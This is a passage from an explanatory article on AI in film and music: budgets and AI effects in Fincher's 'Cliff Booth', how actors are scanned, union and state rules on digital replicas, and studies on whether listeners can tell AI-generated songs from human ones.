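Tomasso also lists "full body performance swaps", the charge that conflicts most directly with what Fincher has said. Tomasso may have seen a digital double like those on the beach, or the star's face on a stunt performer's body, which effects artists were producing well before generative AI. Viewers can't reliably tell these apart by looking. Strange makes the same point about the trailers, saying that films are full of odd flaws and people wrongly blame AI for many of them. He watched the whole film without any AI moment distracting him.

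Most reviewers didn't make much of it either, judging by Tomasso's surprise. *David Fincher Says He’s No ‘Luddite’ When It Comes to AI* (Yee, 2026) quotes him as "shocked it's not in everyone's reviews". One exception was the site *Next Best Picture*, which called the AI in key moments distracting and "an eyesore".

### What *Cliff Booth* cost

Strange puts the film's budget at roughly $120 million, with $40 million for Pitt and another $40 million split between Fincher and Tarantino. That would leave only $40 million to make the film. Most other reports give a total of about $200 million. World of Reel cites the journalist Matt Belloni of the newsletter company Puck, who also lists $40 million for Pitt, and $20 million each for Fincher and Tarantino.

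Several of the $200 million reports rely on Puck, including Dark Horizons' *A Closer Look At The Cliff Booth Budget*, so the number of reports is weak evidence for the figure. But Tarantino called the film "the biggest budget movie I've ever done by a hundred million", as Bleeding Cool reports, and his previous film cost between $90 million and $100 million. Together, these also suggest a budget of about $200 million.

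The other evidence is a $20 million tax credit that California allocated to the production, the most it had ever given a film, according to ITC.ua. At the time, the state generally credited 20% to 25% of a large film's eligible local spending, which excluded pay for stars, directors and writers. The credit therefore implies eligible spending of $80 million to $100 million. With another $80 million in fees, the film must have cost at least $160 million.

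The $120 million figure is probably what remains of $200 million after the three fees. If so, Strange mistook the remainder for the total and subtracted the fees a second time.

*Cliff Booth* is not a mid-budget film by either budget figure. The first film barely qualified as one. It had a budget of $90 million and grossed $377 million, according to AceShowbiz. The sequel cost about twice as much, even though its director had better AI tools and was keen to use them.

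The three fees come to 40% of a $200 million budget, and AI did not reduce them. If AI had cut the cost of effects from $40 million to $20 million, the production would have saved as much as Fincher's fee, or half of Pitt's. Pitt's $40 million would pay for a film at the bottom of the range he wants to revive. The comparison is slightly unfair to him, because streaming services tend to pay stars more upfront instead of a share of later profits. Still, for a producer who wants Pitt in a $60 million film, his fee is a much bigger problem than the cost of visual effects.

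Strange is certain that AI saved Fincher millions but gives no calculation, and Fincher hasn't given a figure in the remarks that reporters quote. The re-lipping may have saved some days of re-recording, and two stars didn't have to return to a location for the beach scene. Neither saving is likely to make much difference to $200 million.

Fincher's larger idea is to shoot less. He told *The Big Picture* that he imagines hiring the same people, building the same handcrafted sets, and filming the *master*, a wide shot of the whole scene, 20 or 25 times. AI would then correct the focus and remove hair from in front of an eye. According to Фильм Про, it would also create the close-ups from existing footage. *David Fincher Details His Vision for AI Filmmaking* (Welch, 2026) quotes his promise that "people will only have to do it 15 times".

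Suppose lighting a shot takes three hours and each take lasts five minutes. Shooting fifteen takes instead of fifty would cut the total time from 430 minutes to 255, or by 41%. Generating the close-ups would save more time, since the crew wouldn't have to light them. But Fincher is famous for shooting dozens of takes, and a director who normally stops at five would gain only from the close-ups. For an ordinary mid-budget drama, the time saved on close-ups could still be worth more than cheaper effects, because the production pays for the crew, location and cast every day of filming.

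### When choosing becomes performing

Films already contain other people's decisions about an actor's performance, which is Pitt's objection to a copy. An editor picks the best of many takes, puts a line from one take over a shot of the back of the actor's head from another, and may use a look the actor gave before the director called "action". Actors rarely control any of this, so if "my choices" means the final decision about what appears on screen, Pitt has worked without that control for decades. Fincher, not Pitt, approved the takes used in *Se7en* and *Fight Club*.

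The argument is stronger if it concerns where the options come from. In ordinary editing, the director can choose only from what the actor did. Pitt might play a line angrily in one take and wearily in the next, and both performances are his even if Fincher discards the one Pitt preferred.

AI re-lipping lets editors combine an actor's face from one take with his voice from another, even in close-up. Previously, they could do this only when his mouth was out of sight. With 25 takes of a line, they have 625 possible pairings of face and voice, of which Pitt performed only 25. He made every expression and every sound, but he may have kept his voice flat in one take precisely because his face was showing so much. If editors put that voice with a blank face from another take, the line means something he never played.

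This is still selection in an important sense, because the director has to find the two halves among things Pitt actually did. Fincher's remark about sliders fairly describes where selection ends, since a director who can ask for "the same look, but 20% sadder" and get it no longer depends on what the actor did.

Software can also alter a performance without a slider. Fincher has proposed making close-ups from a master shot. Pitt's face might be 120 pixels high in the wide picture but need to be 1,500 in a cinema close-up, so each original pixel would have to become about 156. The software would have to supply the tension around the eyes and the slight movement of a lip, which are largely why directors shoot close-ups. It could also produce 100 slightly different versions. A director would choose among them much as an editor does, but Pitt's acting would barely limit what they show. With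 enough versions, picking a sad one has the same result as asking the software for it.

So choosing among options becomes creating the performance once those options no longer depend on what the actor did. The amount of the picture that a camera recorded is a poor guide to whether this has happened. The old man's face in *Benjamin Button* was entirely digital, yet Pitt decided when it smiled. A generated close-up in a Fincher film might start from real footage of Pitt on set and contain very little of his judgement.

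A copy trained on Pitt's films would learn from hundreds of his choices, but he made those choices for other characters in other scenes. The copy could give a grieving father the half-smile that worked for a stuntman, and it would look like Pitt without being what he would have done. A figure added months later also can't affect the rest of the scene during filming, as Pitt can. If he pauses unexpectedly, Caan has to react, and the director may decide that the pause is better than the script.

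None of this shows that a copy would be worse. Audiences have long cared about animated characters whose every gesture came from an animator, and Pitt conceded that a person with a story to tell could get somewhere with AI. His argument is a good reason not to credit such a performance to him, but a weaker reason for a producer to hire him, especially if the producer could save $40 million by settling for a copy.

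## How actors are scanned and who owns the scans

Artists can keep using a body scan long after the actor has left. Pitt says he has always owned his scans and had them destroyed. Few actors can get those terms, which would protect an unknown actor more than they protect someone as famous as Pitt.

### A scanning session

The actor stands inside a ring of cameras, often a hundred or more, which all fire at the same instant so a slight sway doesn't distort the result. Lamps on every side light the actor evenly, with almost no shadows. For a body scan, the actor wears close-fitting clothes or the film's costume and holds both arms away from the body so they don't hide the ribs.

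Software then looks for the same detail, such as a mole, in many of the photographs and calculates its position. For two cameras side by side, pointing the same way, the formula is:

**z = f · b / d**

Here z is the distance from the cameras to the mole, b is the distance between the cameras, f is the focal length of the lenses in pixels, and d is how many pixels the mole shifts between the two pictures. If b is 20 cm, f is 8,000 and d is 1,600, the mole is 100 cm away. If d is 1,601, it is about 0.6 mm closer. The software can measure shifts smaller than a pixel and compares pictures from many pairs of cameras, so it can record fine wrinkles. It joins the measured points into a surface of small triangles.

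The photographs also record the colour of the skin. Polarising filters on the lamps and lenses remove the shine from one set of pictures, and a second set includes it. Artists compare the two sets to tell how shiny each part of the face is, which they need to know to light it convincingly in a new scene.

Next, the actor holds a series of set expressions, such as eyes shut tight, lips pursed or one eyebrow raised. Artists match up the scans so that each point on the face, such as the corner of the mouth, has the same number in every scan. Subtracting the resting face from each expression gives the movements that Digital Domain combined to animate Pitt's old head in *Benjamin Button*.

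For the virtual skeleton that moves the body, artists decide how strongly each bone pulls on each point of the skin. For a point near the elbow:

**p′ = w₁ · p₁ + w₂ · p₂**

The point's new position is p′ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂, where p₁ is where the point would be if it moved only with the upper arm, p₂ is where it would be if it moved only with the forearm, and the weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1. If the upper arm stays still, the forearm alone would carry the point 10 cm, and w₂ is 0.3, then the point moves 3 cm. Poor weights make the elbow collapse inward when it bends.

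### What productions do with scans

The agency report in Deccan Chronicle lists stunts, battle scenes and de-ageing as uses of scans. In a stunt, artists can put the star's face on a stunt performer or replace the whole body for a fall that no one could survive. In a battle, they can turn 50 scanned extras into an army by varying their clothes and movements. Film-makers can also enlarge a crowd without scans by *tiling*, which means filming the same people in several positions and joining the shots.

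An old scan is more useful than a new one for de-ageing. A scan of an actor at 43 gives artists the right jaw and cheeks for a flashback filmed when he is 63. Scans also let a production place absent actors in a scene, as Fincher did on the beach in *Cliff Booth*.

### What Pitt gave up by destroying his

Pitt has been scanned for 20 years, since about the time of *Benjamin Button*. "I own them and I destroy them", he told *Esquire* of the scans, summing up his contracts. He attributed his caution to being a "paranoid Ozark boy", having grown up in Missouri's Ozark hills. The contracts are private, so outsiders can't check the wording or confirm that every copy of the scans has been destroyed.

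In the remarks Deccan Chronicle and Cooper-Fiske quote, Pitt doesn't explain why he now wishes he had kept the scans. De-ageing is a likely reason. Nobody can now measure his face at 43, so artists who want to recreate it must work from old films and photographs, in which make-up, lenses and lighting disguise its shape. If he had a set of scans taken over 20 years, he could also license them to producers or leave them to his children.

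But he would have had to keep them safe. A stolen scan can't be replaced like a stolen password, because the actor can't change his face. He or his heirs might also have come under pressure to license the scans, and destroying them removed that risk. Destroying the files was a sensible choice in 2006, when few people could do much with them, but they would have become more useful to him as the tools improved.

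Destroying a scan is also difficult. The effects company may hold the original photographs, the 3D model, several corrected versions and a backup, and it may have sent some of them to another company. It could also have trained an AI model on them, and a clause that covers only "the scans" might not apply to that model. An actor could ask for one encrypted copy and written confirmation that everyone else has deleted theirs, which would have given Pitt most of what he wanted from both choices.

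### Four meanings of "I own them"

When Pitt says he owns his scans, he could mean any of four things, and a different person may hold each of them.

*Possession* means having the files. An effects company usually has them because it made them, regardless of the contract terms. Possession gives no legal right to use a scan, but nobody can use a scan without a copy.

*Copyright* is the right to stop others copying a creative work. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, tells members in its *FAQs on AI* that the employer legally owns all materials created from their work on a film, and that the need for their consent is a negotiated exception to the employer's rights. For a plain scan, the employer's copyright may be weaker than this suggests. In *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), a US appeals court held that exact digital models of Toyota cars were not original enough for copyright, despite the many hours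 spent making them. A studio could argue that lighting and retouching a face involve more creative choices, but an actor's natural features are not anyone's creative work.

*Contractual permission* determines what a production may do with the scan. The contract might limit the scan's use to certain scenes in one film and require its deletion afterward. It binds only the people who signed it, so a thief or a rival AI company that used Pitt's scan would not be in breach of contract.

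In America, *likeness rights* come from state law and bind even people who have no contract with the actor. They protect the recognisable face or voice rather than the file, so Pitt would keep them even if he destroyed every scan. They have large exceptions, particularly for films, news and satire.

Pitt's clause probably gave him possession of his scans and control over who could use them, and it may also have transferred any copyright in them. He had rights to his likeness even without a contract.

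### What the union won in 2023

Scans were one cause of the 2023 actors' strike. According to the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, studios wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and use the replicas for any purpose. The Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which negotiates for the studios, denied at the time that it had asked for unlimited reuse.

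SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), a memorandum of agreement with the studios, requires producers to give an actor 48 hours' notice before scanning them for a digital replica, or notice on hiring if the scan is less than 48 hours away. The actor must sign or initial the consent separately. Scanning counts as work, and an actor scanned on a separate day generally gets a day's pay.

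Consent to scanning doesn't cover every later use. If the producer wants the replica to perform new material in the same film, the actor must agree to a "reasonably specific description" of it. The producer must also estimate how many days the actor would have worked and pay for them, unless the actor's fee already covers that time. Using the replica in another film requires new consent and a separate negotiation. The producer can't obtain this consent in the original contract, except for named films in a planned series such as a trilogy.

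The rules on consent and pay for use have wide exceptions. Producers don't have to follow them when a replica does something that would put a human's life or health at serious risk, or when nobody would recognise the actor. They also need no consent to change timing, continuity, tone of voice or dialogue in finished footage. Fincher's re-lipping of lines from different takes would probably count as such a change, so an actor who wants a say in it has to negotiate for one.

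An actor who objects to scanning can refuse, but SAG-AFTRA admits that the producer can then hire someone else. An actor who finds out later that a studio broke the rules can go to arbitration and win money, but the arbitrator can't order the studio to delete the replica or take it out of the film. The 2023 terms for principal actors also don't require deletion when a film is finished, although Pitt's contracts did.

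### What changed in 2026

SAG-AFTRA members approved a new contract on 4 June 2026, with 91.42% of returned ballots in favour, according to the union's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The contract runs until the end of June 2030. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the main changes for actors' agents.

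A studio may no longer need to scan an actor, because it can build a replica from footage it has already shot for the film. Under the 2023 definition, a replica made for an actor's own film required the actor's "physical participation", so a studio might have argued that one made only from footage fell outside the rules. The new contract's most important change for replicas is to give these "no scan" replicas the same protection as scanned ones.

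It also closes a loophole. A producer needs no consent if the altered performance remains substantially "as scripted", and under the old wording a studio could have relied on a script written after filming. Now a script counts only if the actor had received it by the last day of filming the scene.

Producers must have a business reason for scanning someone, though they don't automatically have to disclose it. They must restrict access to replicas and take reasonable steps to protect them. A studio that sells a replica remains responsible for how the buyer uses it, unless the union approves the buyer and the buyer accepts the contract's rules. These terms would matter if a company holding scans collapsed, as MPC's parent group did in 2025. In 2023 the union warned that bankruptcy law might create exceptions to the consent requirement.

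Studios can't use replicas to get around a strike if the use needs consent and the actor could have refused to work. Studios will also need an actor's consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language, but only for films that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027. For films that start shooting earlier, they can dub the actor in the actor's own cloned voice without asking.

The agents' summary lists no duty to delete a scan and no right to refuse AI training. If a studio is paid to license performances to an outside company for training a commercially available AI system, it must notify the union and, if asked, discuss the licence. The discussion may cover payment, but the studio doesn't have to agree to pay.

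#### Synthetic performers

A synthetic performer looks human but depicts no identifiable person, so there is no actor to ask for consent. The best-known example is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress". The 2023 contract required producers who wanted to use a synthetic performer in place of a human actor to notify the union and negotiate.

The new contract goes further. Studios agree that they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value" over both a human on set and a digital replica of a real actor. This is a demanding test because, according to the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, there is very little difference between what a replica and a synthetic performer can do.

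The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. A producer could argue that saving $5 million is valuable, and the union would surely reply that "value" refers to the film, not its budget. An arbitrator may have to decide, and could award more than an actor would have earned in the role. Crabtree-Ireland expects negotiation and arbitration to take about a month, and that delay is also a deterrent when a crew is waiting.

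The union had been expected to seek a simpler rule, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax", under which a production using a synthetic performer would pay into a fund what it would have paid a union actor. Studio sources told TheWrap that this was unacceptable because the use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. The tax would always have removed the saving on wages, while the agreed test might let a studio keep the saving if it wins the argument.

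### One scan, three actors

Suppose the makers of the imaginary thriller on the quay hire a supporting actor for one day at $2,000 and scan her that afternoon. The table shows what they would need for some later uses of the scan.

| Later use | New consent? | Compulsory extra pay |
|---|---|---|
| Moving her to the back seat in a car scene she acted | No, if the scene is still substantially as scripted | None |
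| Newly written scenes that would have taken her three days | Yes | $6,000 |
| A fall that would seriously endanger anyone | No | None |
| A sequel not named in her contract | Yes, after she has finished being hired for this film | At least the minimum daily rate |
| A video game | Yes | At least the minimum under any union contract that covers it |

The car scene is an example from the contract. Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Regulations* gives a similar example from *An American Pickle* (2020), in which Seth Rogen plays two men from the same family. The lawyer Tara Aaron-Stelluto says that if one of them had been a replica and Rogen had acted in the same scene, he would have been owed no extra pay.

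A background actor scanned for the harbour crowd has weaker financial protection. If he is scanned on a separate day, he gets the daily minimum, which is $231 from July 2026, according to SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)*. He gets no further fee when artists add his replica to the crowd in this film, but if it is used in a principal role, the producer has to pay him at least a principal actor's minimum. To use the replica in a sequel, the producer has to pay him at least another $231 and get his consent, which can't be obtained when hiring him for the first film.

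Many background actors had signed vouchers giving producers their "simulated likeness and voice". In *A.I. Background Basics* (2024), SAG-AFTRA tells them that such wording is void where it conflicts with the union's contract. This helps actors who know the rule and can risk annoying an employer.

Producers also can't use replicas to avoid hiring the number of background actors the contract requires. Doing so would save a mid-budget film very little. Hiring 200 background actors for three days costs $138,600 at the minimum rate, which is all they would earn from the film. Pension and health contributions bring the total to about $168,000, less than 0.3% of a $60 million budget, although food, costumes and transport would add to it.

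The star of the thriller gets less from the union contract than either of them, but doesn't need more. Actors guaranteed at least $80,000 for a film fall under Schedule F. They can likewise refuse consent, but have no right to extra pay for being scanned or for use of the replica. Pitt can demand a fee, approval of each shot and the destruction of the files, and the studio will probably agree because it wants him in the film.

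Schedule F works worst for an actor earning $85,000. She is in the same category as someone earning $40 million but lacks that actor's bargaining power. A supporting actor on a lower fee may receive thousands of dollars for extra scenes that use a replica, while she receives nothing for them unless her agent asked for payment.

### State laws and the NO FAKES Act

The union contract covers only productions that have signed it. California and New York also have laws that protect people outside the union, and both states strengthened them at the start of 2025.

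Section 927 of California's Labor Code makes a contract clause about a digital replica unenforceable if the replica would do work the person would otherwise have done in person, the clause doesn't describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity, and the person had neither a lawyer negotiating the replica rights nor a union contract that deals with replicas. Section 5-302 of New York's General Obligations Law is very similar. Both laws help a newcomer who signs a contract alone more than an actor whose lawyer accepted a vague clause.

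Both states also restrict the use of a living person's likeness without consent, mainly in advertising and other commercial uses. Section 3344 of California's Civil Code allows damages of at least $750. A feature film that used a replica of Pitt without his consent would be a harder case, because free-speech law strongly protects creative works. A court would have to decide whether the replica was commentary or a way to avoid hiring him.

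Under a California law in effect since 2025, anyone who uses a digital replica of a dead performer in a film without the heirs' consent can owe at least $10,000, with exceptions for uses such as news, satire and biography. The protection lasts 70 years after death, compared with 40 in New York. Since June 2026, New York has also required advertisers to disclose synthetic performers in ads.

The federal NO FAKES Act would give everyone in the United States a right over realistic digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Websites would have to remove unauthorised replicas after a complaint. A living adult could license the right for no more than ten years at a time, so a young actor couldn't sign away the rights to her likeness for life. Critics of the bill worry that websites would remove lawful parody to avoid being sued.

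Members of Congress reintroduced the bill in April 2025. At the June 2026 convention of America's main union federation, delegates from SAG-AFTRA (2026) still spoke in support of a resolution on it. Without a federal law, an actor's protection depends partly on which state's law applies.

### Equity's campaign in Britain

Many American films shoot in Britain, as *Bitcoin* did. British actors can't rely on a general right to control their likeness, so they have to combine contracts, performers' rights and data protection law. A scan of an identifiable person is personal data, so an actor can ask a company what it holds and, in some circumstances, require it to delete the data. In autumn 2025 the actors' union Equity threatened to organise large numbers of these requests, which would be expensive for producers who keep careless records.

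Equity then asked members working in film and television whether they would refuse to be scanned on set to secure AI protections. In December 2025 it announced that about 75% had voted, and more than 99% of those had said yes. The vote was indicative, so it tested opinion but didn't authorise industrial action. Without a formal ballot, an actor who refused a scan could still have lost the job or broken a contract.

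The threat is strong because scans are hard to replace at short notice. If a production plans a stunt around a digital double and the whole cast refuses to be scanned, it has to redesign the scene. Equity's approach is also fairer to unknown actors than individual bargaining, because a producer can easily replace one extra who refuses, but not everyone at once. American actors gave up most of this power for the length of their contract when they ratified it.

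### A copy without a scan

Destroying a scan protects an actor only if it would be hard for anyone to make a copy of him without it. It is no longer hard to copy Pitt without a scan. Thirty films with an hour of him in each would contain about 2.6 million frames of his face, at many ages and from almost every angle. The video of him fighting Tom Cruise was made from a text prompt, without a scan.

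A scan is still better for some jobs. It gives artists exact measurements, skin without make-up and a figure they can light from any direction, while a model using published footage can only estimate what the footage doesn't show. A studio would probably pay for a scan to make a close-up for a cinema screen, but someone making a social media clip wouldn't need one.

A background actor may have appeared on screen for only a few seconds, out of focus. The scan could be the film business's only detailed record of his face, and deleting it would make a good copy much harder to produce. Background actors would therefore benefit most from a clause requiring the scan to be destroyed, but they are also the least likely to get one.

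Criminals can fake an actor's likeness with much less than a film studio uses. In January 2025 a French woman, identified as Anne, told the television channel TF1 that she had lost about 830,000 euros to people posing as Pitt. *Brad Pitt slams ‘awful’ AI scammers who faked relationship* (Nolan, 2025) reports that this was about $855,000 and that the false relationship lasted more than a year. The fraudsters sent AI-generated pictures, some appearing to show Pitt in hospital, and asked for money for his treatment.

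Those pictures only had to convince one person who already believed she was talking to Pitt, so they didn't need to look real on a cinema screen or match from one shot to the next. The messages she exchanged with the fraudsters probably did more to convince her than the images. Pitt warned fans not to respond to unsolicited approaches online. He might have had a claim against the fraudsters for using his likeness, if he could have found them, but any compensation would have gone to him and not to Anne.

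## AI-generated songs and the human voice

Pitt told *Esquire* that the AI song he had heard was good but "not going to be the same as hearing her voice". Neither Deccan Chronicle nor Cooper-Fiske names the song, the software or the woman he meant. If the song imitated a real singer, he was comparing a copy with the original. If not, "her" probably meant any woman who sings, which fits the words that followed, "a woman's voice, a person's voice".

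The concert he contrasted with AI was very likely part of the first solo tour by Flea, the bassist of the Red Hot Chili Peppers. Flea's band played the Alhambra in Paris on 28 and 29 May 2026, according to Shore Fire Media's *Flea Kicks Off First Solo Tour With The Honora Band* (2026). *Watch Radiohead’s Thom Yorke Join Flea In London* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Thom Yorke of Radiohead joined the band in London on 26 May for two songs, including Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up".

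By the time Pitt talked about the song, he knew it was AI-generated. He may have heard something missing from the voice, or he may care that a person is singing even if the recording sounds the same. Researchers can test the first explanation by hiding where a song came from, and the second by changing the label on the same recording.

### How a song generator works

A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the air pressure at one instant. A three-minute song in one channel, at 32,000 numbers a second, has 5.76 million, far too many for a model to predict one at a time. So engineers first train one network to compress sound and another to restore it.

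MusicGen, an open model from Meta, cuts the sound into pieces a fiftieth of a second long. An encoder turns each piece into a short list of numbers, z, and the software finds the closest match among 2,048 stored patterns. It subtracts that pattern, matches what is left against a second set of 2,048, and does this twice more:

**z ≈ c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄**

Each c is a pattern stored in one of four lists. The software keeps only each pattern's position in its list and uses that position as a code. With 2,048 patterns in each list, about 17.6 trillion combinations are possible. The three-minute song becomes 36,000 codes.

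A second model learns to predict the codes from a text description. During training it receives the start of a real piece of music and gives a probability to every possible next code, and engineers adjust it to raise the probability of the code that came next. To make new music, the software picks a code at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and predicts again. A generator that produces vocals also receives the lyrics. A decoder then turns the finished codes back into sound.

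Other generators work on the whole clip at once. *MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) compared ten music generators, several of them diffusion models like those that generate video. Another, MAGNeT, starts with the codes hidden and fills them in. Suno and Udio, the best-known commercial services, publish little about their designs.

Predicting one code after another may help to explain the "repetitive nature" Pitt noticed. Once a phrase has occurred twice, a third occurrence becomes more likely, and the basic method has no step for planning a change in the last chorus. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) describes a 2022 study by Déguernel and colleagues in which Irish folk musicians also picked out AI tunes partly by their excessive repetition. But human pop songwriters use repetition on purpose, so it is a poor test for AI music on its own.

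The decoder can leave traces too. When it expands a few codes into thousands of numbers, it tends to produce small, evenly spaced peaks in the sound's frequencies. The streaming service Deezer uses these peaks to detect AI tracks, according to Liu and colleagues. They also found chord sequences that musicians would rarely use and passages that no one could physically perform. AI songs therefore differ from human ones, but people may never notice the differences that software can measure.

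### A voice without a singer

An AI music model generates a song's voice by the same process as its drums. The model has trained on many recordings of people singing, so it can predict which sounds go with the word "love" on a high note, where a breath usually falls and how a long note starts to waver. The resulting voice may slightly resemble thousands of singers without closely resembling any of them. No singer performed the song or decided to hold back on the second verse, although the person who wrote the prompt may have asked for a sad voice and rejected ten attempts.

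One common way to clone a person's voice, *voice conversion*, needs a performance by another singer. The software keeps the words, pitch and timing of that performance and replaces the singer's tone with the cloned person's. When a singer holds the A below middle C, the vocal folds vibrate 220 times a second and also produce overtones at 440, 660 and so on. The shape of the throat and mouth strengthens some overtones and weakens others, which is a large part of why two people singing the same note sound different.

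A converted song can therefore contain one person's real performance in another person's voice, much as the old man's digital face in *Benjamin Button* carried Pitt's acting. By Pitt's own standard, a performance belongs to whoever made the choices in it, so the song would belong mostly to the person who sang into the microphone. But the person whose voice was copied has the stronger legal complaint, because of likeness rights. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that the singer SZA has complained of hearing AI covers of Olivia Dean, who "can't even collect the streams".

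Clones of speaking voices are already convincing. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which people mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. They correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Singing is harder to imitate in some ways because long notes expose flaws in the voice, but a backing band can hide them.

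### Whether listeners can tell

The most widely quoted listening test comes from Deezer (2025), which hired Ipsos to survey 9,000 adults in eight countries that October. Each person heard three tracks and was asked whether each was fully AI-generated. Two were AI-generated rock songs and the third was an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Deezer reported that 97% of participants couldn't tell the difference.

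O'Brien pointed out in *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* that the 97% figure counts everyone who made even one mistake. Someone who got two of the three tracks right still failed. Even so, people tossing a coin for each track would have passed 12.5% of the time, much more often than the actual 3%. Perhaps people rarely suspected AI. If they had called each track AI at random one time in five, 3.2% would have passed, and they would have judged 40% of the tracks correctly.

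O'Brien played the same tracks to ten people, who were right 43% of the time, close to that estimate. Several told him that one song was so obviously AI that they assumed it was a trick and called it real. The sample is small, but these answers show that people taking a quiz can notice something odd and still answer wrongly. Three rock tracks are also too few to represent AI music in general, and Deezer has an interest in the result because it promotes its own detection software.

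Listeners scored better in a more careful experiment. *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) paired AI-generated songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit with human songs by independent artists, taken from a collection that predates Suno. Some pairs were random, while others matched closely in sound and genre. The researchers kept answers only from the 308 people who passed an attention check and knew none of the songs.

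Listeners could name either song as AI, or answer "both", "neither" or "can't tell". Among the answers that named one song, 53% were right for random pairs, which is no better than chance. The share was 66% for similar pairs and 75% for similar pairs with lyrics. Including the 43% of answers that didn't name one song, listeners were right about a third of the time.

A close match probably helps because the listener can compare two voices doing nearly the same thing. With a folk ballad and a metal song, it is hard to tell whether an odd sound comes from the software or the style. People who had played an instrument for more than ten years and people who already knew about AI music did better. Listeners commented most often on vocals, and those who answered correctly relied more on vocal, sound and technical clues. One listener complained of a robotic voice that never seemed to switch between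 chest and head registers.

This is the best evidence that Pitt could have heard a difference in the voice. But people rarely hear an AI song next to a closely matched human one, and the songs dated from 2023 to early 2025, so songs from newer software may be harder to detect. In blind comparisons for *Melody or Machine* (2025), listeners chose which of two songs sounded more realistic, and songs from several generators scored higher than the human ones. Judging by the scores, listeners would find the researchers' own Udio songs more realistic than those in an earlier collection about 77% of the time.

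Musical training doesn't guarantee a better result. Chang and Jing (2026), in *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, asked 71 musically trained people to judge whether each of 18 melodies was by a person, an AI or both. The link between the true answers and their judgements was statistically significant but very small. The melodies had no vocals, so the listeners lacked the clue that helped most in the test of matched songs.

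People may also respond to a difference they cannot identify. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviewed 18 listening studies, including one in which 101 participants heard Japanese pop. Those listeners had trouble telling AI songs from human ones, yet rated the human ones as more emotionally intense. That would fit Pitt's reaction to a song that was "pretty damn good" but lacking something. However, the AI and human songs were different songs, so the human ones may simply have been better written or recorded.

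### What a label changes

To test whether people value knowing that a person made the music, researchers must keep the sound the same and change only what listeners believe. Stammer and colleagues made 76 instrumental pieces with AI and played 18 to each of 178 people. They told one group the music was by AI and another that it came from film soundtracks. On a scale of 1 to 5, the average rating was 2.88 for music labelled as AI and 3.18 for the supposed soundtracks.

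The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for each person's attitude to AI and other traits. People who liked AI in general liked the music more, whatever label they saw. The choice of software had a bigger effect than the label, and Suno's pieces scored about 0.6 higher than Stable Audio's.

A label can also affect what people imagine. For *Is there a “mind” behind the music?* (2026), Wu and Holmes played short instrumental pieces to 300 Americans and labelled each as composed by a human or by AI. Half of the labels were deliberately wrong. Listeners imagined a story for 57% of the pieces labelled human and 50% of those labelled AI. Whether a human or AI had actually composed the piece made no significant difference. Listeners also perceived less intent to express something in the pieces labelled AI, which may be why they imagined stories for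 fewer of them.

Researchers He and Sun found that the effects of believing music is AI-made vary a good deal. In a 2024 experiment by Ansani and colleagues, 120 people gave identical piano recordings lower ratings when they believed an AI was playing. Shank and colleagues found a bias against supposed AI composers in classical music but little or none in some electronic music. When another team put random labels on eight AI-generated pop songs, 64 listeners reported more positive emotion for the ones labelled as AI-generated.

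These experiments mostly used instrumental music. *Moral echoes* (Fleckenstein, Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, 2026) tested songs with vocals, so it is more relevant to Pitt's remark. Norwegian singers recorded three songs, and the researchers used voice conversion to replace their voices with cloned ones. They told half of the 400 British and American listeners that a human musician had created and performed the songs, and the other half that an AI model had.

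The label made no significant difference to how much people liked the songs, how moved they felt or how connected they felt to the music. After a neutral description, the AI label lowered liking by an estimated 4 points out of 100, with a margin of error from a 10-point fall to a 2-point rise, so a small effect is still possible. Descriptions of bad behaviour by the musician or the AI did lower the ratings, so listeners were taking in what they read.

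The experiment may underestimate how much a human voice matters. The listeners couldn't understand Norwegian, and much of the feeling that someone is confiding in you depends on the words. They also had no history with the singer. Someone who has followed Yorke for 30 years would probably care more about a fake of his voice than about a fake of a singer they didn't know.

### Hearing a difference or caring who sings

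The evidence better supports the idea that people value knowing a person is singing than the idea that they can usually hear the difference. Most listeners can't reliably pick out an AI song unless they have a similar human one to compare it with. Labeling a recording as AI or human sometimes changes how people respond to the same recording, but the effect is usually modest, and the best test with singing didn't find one.

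People express much stronger views in surveys. In the Deezer survey, 80% wanted clear labels on fully AI-generated music, and 40% of streaming users said they would skip it without listening. Yet 66% said they would try it at least once out of curiosity. People who say they would skip a song don't have to act on it, and in another experiment in He and Sun's review, resistance to AI music weakened once people had heard some.

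It can also be hard to separate how much listeners enjoy music from who they believe made it. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 32 of the 34 people who preferred a calm AI track to a human one thought a person had composed the AI track. They may have liked it because they believed a person made it, or assumed a person made it because they liked it.

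Streaming data don't clearly show whether people want to hear AI-generated songs either. In late 2025, fully AI-generated songs made up 34% of the tracks delivered to Deezer each day but only about 0.5% of streams, and up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent. The small share of streams may reflect a lack of interest, but Deezer also keeps such songs out of its recommendations, and most new human songs find few listeners too. The Velvet Sundown, a band whose songs and pictures were all AI-generated, had more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025, according to Wu and Holmes.

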